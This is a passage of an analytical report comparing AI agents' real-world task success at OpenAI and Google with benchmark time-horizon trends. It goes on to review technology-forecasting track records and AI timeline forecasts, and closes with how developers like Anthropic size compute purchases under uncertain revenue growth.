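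Agents with a short 80% horizon can also complete some longer tasks. If a job of just over two hours consisted of eight 16-minute steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, an agent would finish it 17% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so they must either recover from many of their errors or do some kinds of work reliably and fail at others. The gap between 79% and 25% in the table suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal.

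### How far real work falls short of the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, has the most detailed comparison of these figures with the benchmark trend. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

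Naam based the benchmark estimates on a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates are about six hours, or 41 times Google's nine minutes, and about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. He says the gap is widening because OpenAI's horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend.

Planning depends heavily on whether the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is constant or widening. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every 131 days, as it does on METR's benchmark, it would reach today's benchmark level in 22 months. If it doubled every nineteen months, that would take about eight years. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth soon makes up for even a hundredfold shortfall, so his argument depends mainly on the growth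 rate.

Part of the shortfall may arise because METR timed people new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know it well. OpenAI's September definition, the estimated time a human would take, doesn't specify how well that person knows the code. Naam notes that people put the effect of familiarity at up to tenfold, well short of the 33-fold gap at OpenAI. But a tenfold correction would leave a factor of only 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, which the benchmark trend would cover in seven to nine months.

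Familiarity with the code shortens every task by a similar factor, so it cannot explain slow growth, but impossible requests can. Suppose a fixed share of requests are so vague, or depend on such broken tools, that no agent could complete them. The success rate on the remaining tasks is then higher than the recorded rate, and the correction matters most where the recorded rate is highest. The next table removes this share from both months and repeats the two-range calculation.

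| Impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

If a fifth of requests are impossible, most of the apparent stagnation disappears. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, and a fifth may be too high. Naam also had success rates for more months, and he found that his adjustment barely changed his overall conclusions. His unadjusted figure must be below 16 minutes, which suggests that agents fail more short tasks than you would expect from the two longer ranges. That could be a real weakness, or many short requests may fail for reasons that have little to do with their length.

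Changes in what researchers delegate are harder to correct for. People may hand over harder work as they trust a new model more, which lowers its success rate and hides some of its improvement. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but the three-hour tasks they delegate can still get harder in other ways.

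The mix can also shift toward tasks that agents already do well. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of use at which agents do best, were among those that grew notably between January and August. If agents' only tasks were serving code and monitoring, their overall success rate would be 39% with a quarter of the tasks in monitoring and 66% with three quarters, even if the agents had not improved at anything. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March.

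OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same saved sample of real requests. Until it does, its figures are better evidence of what agents can do now than of how fast they are improving. The figures make it very doubtful that agents can reliably do a day of ordinary research work alone, despite benchmark horizons of 12 hours or more. They do not show that progress on real work is slow, since at 50% success, which the data cover best, it seems to be nearly as fast as on METR's tests.

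In its late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that agents "rarely perform as well in real-world scenarios as they do in benchmarks", and it treated benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real ability. That is sensible in a safety assessment, where underestimating a model is the worse error. But a company that uses an upper bound to budget for savings from AI will expect too much.

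### Work that nobody has broken into tasks

Even when a request takes an agent eight hours, a person has first decided that the job is worth doing. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), tested what happens when the agent has to make more of those decisions. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power, and six days to produce a paper. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up.

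The original authors reviewed both agents' results and rejected them. Some of the agents' proposed research directions impressed the authors, but the agents had quickly dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course. They stopped with hours left and less than half of their credit spent. Their own automated reviews identified many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of redoing the work.

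This is a small test of two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Newer models have also come out since the summer. But the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and most of the failures it found were errors of judgement, such as misjudging when to drop an idea and when to keep spending. These failures fit METR's November result that models are weaker on tasks with no automatic check.

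OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of work. They said that people came up with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that models helped carry them out. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on the same day as the November post, according to Infobae. Staff who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed some ideas for that model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections of a few projects, and it is hard to reconstruct who had which idea after a long conversation, but they suggest that agents are playing a larger part in at least one area.

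Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this assessment of automation inside Google DeepMind is new, but he complains that many of the 217-page report's scores are hard to interpret.

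Yet the same model also helps with some very large jobs. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* relays Google's account that Argon agents are helping to move programs of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust. A system with an 80% horizon of nine minutes can help with a migration this large because the work divides into thousands of small pieces, and engineers can check each piece with a compiler and existing tests. An agent that fails on one piece in five can try again, as long as something reliably detects the failure. An open-ended research project offers few such checks, so an agent may spend days building on an early mistake.

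### More activity than output

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than they did at the start of the year. Since May, the time agents work each day per researcher has risen elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

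None of this shows how much more research gets done. Someone who starts sixteen agents on the same question and keeps the best answer has done the work of one good attempt. OpenAI also found in September that experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but added that it had much more computing power by then. It expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than such counts, because the work that agents cannot do takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

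OpenAI's staff notice some practical gains. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents evidently answer many of these questions well enough that staff no longer take them to colleagues.

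A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation gives a rough idea of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its number of people, someone who gives the first answer believes that 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them. Each person then gets

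1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

times as much done. The answer about computing power gives 1.4 by the same reasoning.

Both figures are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's heaviest users reported for themselves. The question itself may explain much of the difference. People who lose frontier agents might still have older ones, so their answers could measure only the improvement over those older agents. A manager may also count the lasting harm of losing colleagues, and research output is not proportional to headcount. Still, asking about a trade is probably a better guide than asking people how much faster they feel, because they have to compare agents with something else they value. People's impressions of their own speed proved unreliable in METR's 2025 trial.

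In another small poll of OpenAI researchers, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The model is clearly useful as an assistant, but the poll is weak evidence about whether it could do the engineer's job unsupervised, since the respondents would be there to direct it.

### Why wider use lags behind

OpenAI's researchers work under almost ideal conditions for adopting AI. They have the newest models, colleagues who build them, and no outside supplier to vet. Yet the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day in October, nearly ten times the median. Some jobs need more agents than others, but a gap that large suggests that people also take time to learn a new tool, even under these conditions.

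Most organisations face more obstacles to adopting AI. Amodei gave Patel the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up in minutes. Individual enthusiasts and start-ups still adopt it many months before a large company that sells food. The company has to get approval from its lawyers, arrange access for all its staff and change security permissions, and it may have to rewrite old software that checks the code. An AI system can do some of that work, but someone has to ask it to. Amodei concluded that AI spreads much faster than any earlier technology, though not infinitely fast, and cited Anthropic's revenue growth as evidence.

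Patel thought that AI companies use diffusion as an excuse for what their models cannot do. He argued that an AI system should, in principle, be easier to hire than a person. It can read a company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies, and an employer can copy one that has already done well instead of risking a bad hire. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He reasoned that firms would adopt the models more easily if the models could do the same work. He also saw no surge of new software, although many people said they were starting projects with AI.

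OpenAI's data support part of each argument. Agents fail at three quarters of the serving code they attempt inside the company that built them, and legal or purchasing delays don't explain those failures. This supports Patel's point that adoption looks slow partly because the models lack ability. But there is a tenfold difference between the median user and the heavy user even when both have access to the same models, so the models' ability cannot be the only limit.

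Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within months. He later told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he called it a very weak measure. AI can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which also include setting up systems, testing features and writing memos. Even if AI did all of today's tasks, engineers could move on to managing its work. A company that treats the first of these milestones as the last will expect savings years too early.

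Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the delay will be much longer in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they think can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, a better model does little to speed up adoption, since the model is no longer what holds it back.

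How much such a delay costs depends on how fast the technology moves. If a firm always uses AI with a lag of T, and time horizons double every D, the firm works with models whose horizon is shorter than the best by a factor of

2^(T/D)

With a doubling time of 131 days, a firm whose tools lag the best models by six months is behind by a factor of 2.6, and one that lags by two years is behind by a factor of 48. A fast trend therefore creates a large capability overhang, the gap between what released models can do and what people use them for, even where adoption is quick by historical standards. But as long as the lag stays the same, the firm's tools improve at the same exponential rate as the best models. Amodei's second exponential, the spread of AI through the economy, requires a lag that stays roughly constant or shrinks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lags of decades in some fields, especially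 where mistakes endanger people.

Anthropic's revenue is evidence of quick adoption, because customers don't usually pay for tools they don't use. But it comes from the customers who have adopted most, and tenfold growth from a small base could come largely from programmers, who can install a coding agent themselves and test its work immediately. The revenue is therefore weak evidence of adoption in hospitals, courts or factories. Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, says that people who share his view prefer market indicators to statements from people in the industry. The most useful indicator of diffusion would be how long each new model takes to reach routine use in firms outside software, and whether that time is getting shorter.

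## How past extrapolations and expert forecasts have fared

Chip makers planned around an exponential trend for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip, which was doubling every year, and extended the line. According to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, the doubling slowed to once every two years in the 1970s and then held at that rate. Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a processor it launched in 2014 had over five billion. That is 21 doublings in 43 years, or about one every two years. Someone who extrapolated the two-year doubling in 1975 would have been right for about forty years.

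"Moore's law" originally referred to the number of components on a chip, but Moore noted in *Understanding Moore's Law* that people came to use the name for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. People now use "the exponential" for a similar mix of quantities in AI.

### How a forecast became a timetable

Making smaller transistors takes new machines, materials and tests, which come from many companies and take years to develop. A supplier has no buyers if it finishes before the others, and it delays them if it finishes late. Each company therefore needs to know when the others will be ready, and they used Moore's law to set that date.

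*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Intel and its predecessor Fairchild, describes how Moore and his closest associates publicised the law among the companies Intel relied on for materials and equipment. They also set up the industry's technology roadmaps to steer those companies. The first national roadmap came out in 1994 and extrapolated existing trends to 2010, according to Semiconductor Digest. It became an international roadmap in 1999. Semiconductor Digest's *Time for enlightened self-interest?* (2003) explained that one aim of the roadmap was to give every company its own targets and deadlines.

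Suppliers that believed the semiconductor roadmap had good reason to meet their targets, and the roadmap came true because enough of them did. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* both call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore himself said that it had almost come to drive the industry instead of just recording its progress (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Its long success is therefore weak evidence that exponential trends continue on their own. AI developers also invest because they expect growth, but they have no shared timetable and keep many of their methods secret from each other.

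Coordination could not keep transistors shrinking indefinitely. In February 2016, the Nature article *The chips are down for Moore's law* reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. Packing more circuitry into the same space generated so much heat that the doubling had already begun to falter, according to HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law* (2016). The 2015 roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because smaller ones would no longer be worth the cost, MIT Technology Review reported. Intel had already postponed a new generation of chips planned for 2016.

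Operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate for six decades. A planner who cared about the price of computing would have done better to extrapolate that price than transistor size.

### What it took to stay on the line

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over forty-odd years, that is growth of about 7% a year, so the number of researchers doubled about every ten years, while chip density doubled about five times in the same period. The ratio r from the earlier equation for AI research, which compares the growth of a technology with the growth of research effort, was therefore about 5 for chips.

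Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, objects that this reasoning assumes that more researchers bring faster progress. If hiring made little difference to the pace, the extra researchers would not show whether ideas had become harder to find. The survey finds no evidence for the assumption in Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole economy, where r is about 0.32, and makes a similar criticism of their other cases. For chips the assumption seems reasonable, because the industry had a fixed target and companies had little reason to pay for more researchers than they needed to reach it.

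AI's inputs are growing much faster than the chip industry's did. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so each would rise 18-fold in two to three years. The comparison is rough because one figure counts researchers and the other dollars. Still, the chip industry could keep adding 7% more researchers a year for decades, while no company can quadruple its spending every year for that long.

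### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong extrapolations tend to be, using the cost histories of technologies from transistors to beer. They described each technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is that year's random shock. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line and treat each departure from it as temporary, so that a bad year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk, a bad year changes the starting point for every later year, so the shocks accumulate.

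To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The shocks still to come add τK² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated trend is also uncertain, because it is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that error by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

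variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Most of the error comes from future shocks when the forecast horizon τ is short, and from not knowing the true growth rate once τ exceeds m, the length of the past record.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by forecasting from various points in the past. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on the preceding six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to carry over into the following year, and accounting for this made the model consistent with the results. Longer records gave better forecasts. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

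The test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so expert judgement was not a safe alternative.

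Basing forecasts on a more plausible cause of progress than time doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The same may well be true of AI forecasts that extrapolate from training compute instead of time.

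### What this means for a short record

The next table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, in multiples of K, for records of three lengths. METR's faster trend, which began in 2023, has about three years of data up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's full series has about seven. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes for solar panels.

| Years ahead | 3 years of data | 7 years of data | 33 years of data |
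|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Applying this to time horizons requires a value for K, the size of a typical shock. The horizon doubled about 2.1 times a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.8 times a year from then to Opus 4.6, so one doubling a year is a reasonable guess. With that value, a three-year forecast from three years of data has a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings, or a factor of about five in either direction. If shocks carry over as they did in the backtest, the factor is about ten.

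The doubling time since 2023 is also less certain than METR's interval of 107 to 161 days suggests, because METR fits a straight line. If progress followed a random walk with shocks of one doubling a year, the interval would be about 90 to 220 days. Only a longer record would narrow it much, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, however many models are tested each year.

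The value of K is a guess, and Farmer and Lafond studied costs, not abilities. But they found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data, with its cost halving about every ten months, and time horizons have doubled more than twice as fast. An uncertain trend can still be useful. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that prices would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%.

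### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its forecasts more often than most. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI agents taking over programming and AI research by 2027 and then rapidly building superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning it was faster than the team expected on average. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, though he considered 2027 the most likely single year. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the same forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

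| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all authors) | 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same test for research staff, which makes it a harder milestone.

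AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The project attributes much of the change to expecting less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in The Guardian and cited in Antenna 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, said many others had also pushed their dates back during the year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

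In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had reached 65% of what was predicted. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The graders estimated that revenue had reached 80% of the prediction, but that uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to work at AI companies, had reached only 17%. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. An average of such different measures depends mostly on which ones the graders include.

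Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder more than a year earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's subsequent study of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress there 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and put the chance of AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

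Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. It seems more likely that the model's error bars were too narrow than that something unlikely happened, because the surprise was in how much AI helps with research before it can do all of it, the same quantity that had led them to push their dates back in December.

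The surprise may also be smaller than it looks. At the low end of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.2-fold, the level Lifland and colleagues considered for May in one version of their model.

Their November post used several methods. Extending recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, gave a date in the second half of 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These results support each other less than independent estimates would, since they rely heavily on recent data from one company. Anthropic's faster trend also rests on only about a year of data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, half the variance of a forecast one year ahead from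 one year of data already comes from the uncertain growth rate.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, because AI companies were already reporting rapid internal progress. The forecasters published their update before OpenAI's November figures, which showed much less acceleration, as Mother Jones notes.

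### Panels and surveys

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts therefore give AGI by 2050 about a 40% chance (half of 80%).

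The institute's forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

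AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. The forecast was probably never very firm, since it moved by thirteen years in one year.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, by contrast, median forecasts for general AI were later in late July 2026 than in early 2025. The July medians were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. They predate METR's study, so they don't reflect its findings.

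### Definitions and trends

Some of these people disagree because they are forecasting different things. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), a personal web publication, claims that most debates about AGI dates are about definitions rather than technology. The AI Impacts survey seems to support this. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording of the question rather than a real difference between the milestones.

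A better explanation for the four years between the two Metaculus dates is that the stricter question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and AI may learn office work well before it learns to build one.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons for looking beyond time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagree about whether growth will be faster than exponential. The next table varies the required horizon and the growth pattern to compare their effects, starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and assumes that the first doubling takes 131 days in each case.

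| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten working years | December 2029 | July 2028 |

Requiring a horizon ten times longer delays the milestone by fifteen months if the doubling time is constant, and by six months if it shrinks. Assuming a shrinking doubling time instead of a constant one brings the date forward by eight months for the shorter horizon and seventeen for the longer one. People who trust the trend can therefore disagree by roughly two years, with definitions and growth assumptions mattering about equally.

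The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI much as the AI Futures Project defines AI that can automate all white-collar work, yet their dates are about twenty years apart. A slower reading of METR's chart doesn't explain the gap, since even with the original doubling time of 207 days, AI would handle software tasks of ten working years by early 2032. Most of the panel must expect growth to slow sharply, or doubt that long horizons on software tasks will carry over to other professions. The panel's poor record on benchmarks counts more against the first belief, because forecasters who underestimate test scores can still be right about how slowly AI masters the work of a lawyer or an accountant.

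## Buying computing capacity on a forecast of growth

Forecasters who trust the same trend can disagree by two years without resolving it, but a developer ordering computers has to choose a date. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Over 18 months, revenue rises 32-fold if it grows tenfold a year, but only 11-fold if it grows fivefold a year, so an order sized for the first forecast is nearly three times as large as the second requires.

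### Being wrong by a year

In February 2026, Amodei explained to Patel the danger of buying compute on a forecast of growth. Anthropic had begun the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. On that forecast, the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions, not trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

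The argument holds even if the technology advances quickly. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" might exist in one to two years, but he expected the trillions in revenue to follow a year or two after that. Fortune reported that he allowed for a delay of up to five years, though he was sceptical it would take that long. An AI system might discover a cure quickly, but someone still has to manufacture the drug and get it approved.

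A 20% shortfall is fatal in his example because the company has committed all of its expected revenue to compute. A company that commits less can survive a larger shortfall. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year and arrives δ years late, the company receives 1/g^δ of what it planned on. The same delay therefore removes a larger share of the forecast revenue when the company expects faster growth. A one-year delay leaves a third of that revenue at threefold growth and a tenth at tenfold growth.

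### How much to order

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let cu be the profit lost on each unit of demand that a developer cannot serve, and co the loss on each unit that stands idle. Suppose the developer has ordered Q units and is considering one more. The extra unit earns cu if demand D turns out to be above Q, and loses co if it does not. It is worth buying as long as

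cu · P(D > Q) > co · P(D ≤ Q)

The best order is the one at which the two sides are equal, which gives

P(D ≤ Q) = cu / (cu + co)

If an idle unit loses the developer three times as much money as a missed sale, the right-hand side is 1/4. The developer should then order enough capacity to meet the 25th percentile of forecast demand, which demand has a 75% chance of exceeding.

A developer might expect tenfold growth a year, with fivefold and twentyfold growth one standard deviation away on a logarithmic scale. The 25th percentile of its forecast is then 6.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, the developer should order enough computing capacity for 39-fold growth over two years, although its central forecast is 100-fold.

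The answer depends heavily on the ratio of the two losses, which we can estimate roughly from Anthropic's accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.29 billion. It kept 66% of that revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or about $4.50 for each dollar of serving compute. But most of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use, without which it would soon have no competitive model to sell. Revenue per dollar of *all* compute was $2.08 in the second quarter, which leaves about 69 cents after fees, marketing and the compute itself. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $100 billion of compute, half of it for serving customers, supports $150 billion of revenue.

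| Basis for the estimate | Profit per dollar of compute, if sold | Percentile of demand to order |
|---|---|---|
| Idle unit costs three times a missed sale | $0.33 | 25th |
| Amodei's example, all compute | $0.50 | 33rd |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026, all compute | $0.69 | 41st |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, serving only | $4.50 | 82nd |

These estimates count money spent on unused compute as a total loss. The last row is too optimistic, because it leaves out the cost of developing the models and assumes that extra capacity would sell at prices set during a shortage. The other rows may be somewhat too cautious, since a developer can use unsold capacity for research. If each dollar of unsold capacity produced research worth 40 cents, the percentile in the second row would rise from the 33rd to the 45th. Amodei expects such gains to be modest once research spending is large, because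 returns to compute are logarithmic.

### When a loss ends the company

The formula maximises average profit, so it gives no extra weight to a loss that bankrupts the company. Suppose a unit of compute costs $3 and sells for $4, which keeps the three-to-one ratio. A developer that has no savings and cannot get out of its contracts goes bankrupt if demand falls below three quarters of its order. If growth is as uncertain as before, a developer that orders the 25th percentile of forecast demand has a 14% chance of bankruptcy for capacity needed in one year and a 19% chance for capacity needed in two.

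Few boards would accept that. The next table gives the order, as a share of the central forecast, under stricter rules.

| Rule | Capacity for one year ahead | Capacity for two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile of demand | 63% | 39% |
| At most a 5% chance of ruin | 43% | 14% |
| At most a 1% chance of ruin | 27% | 5% |

Doubling the lead time cuts the order by about two fifths under the first rule and by about four fifths under the last. Bankruptcy depends on the worst forecasts, which worsen fastest as the lead time grows. Savings raise the limit dollar for dollar, since $10 billion in the bank can pay for $10 billion of unused compute. Two developers with the same forecast should therefore place different orders if one has more cash.

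### Flexible contracts

A cancellable contract makes a larger order safer. If the developer could recover half the cost of idle units, co would halve and the formula would give the 40th percentile instead of the 25th. The fixed bill would also be smaller in a bad year.

Being able to buy compute at short notice has the opposite effect on long-term orders. If the $3 unit can also be bought at the last minute for $3.50, ordering too little costs only 50 cents a unit, and the formula sets the order at the 14th percentile of forecast demand. The developer should then order in advance only what it is almost sure to need and buy the rest later at the higher price. This works only if somebody has spare capacity, which is least likely when every developer has underestimated demand at once.

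Anthropic has paid for this kind of flexibility. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though it would still have made a profit without a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If short-term compute costs 50% more than multi-year compute, the premium was about $1.7 billion, a significant but manageable cost in a quarter when revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

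Cancellation rights can also expose the buyer when the seller holds them too. PitchBook (2026) reported mid-year that either side could end Anthropic's deal with SpaceX's AI division, a competitor, at 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move would cost $3–5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the arrangements have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, running into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. It also reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. The totals are similar, but the SpaceX deal costs over three times as much a year.

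### What Anthropic has bet on

Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold yearly growth. Over three months, 80-fold annual growth triples demand and tenfold growth multiplies it by 1.8, so demand ended the quarter at only about 1.7 times the plan.

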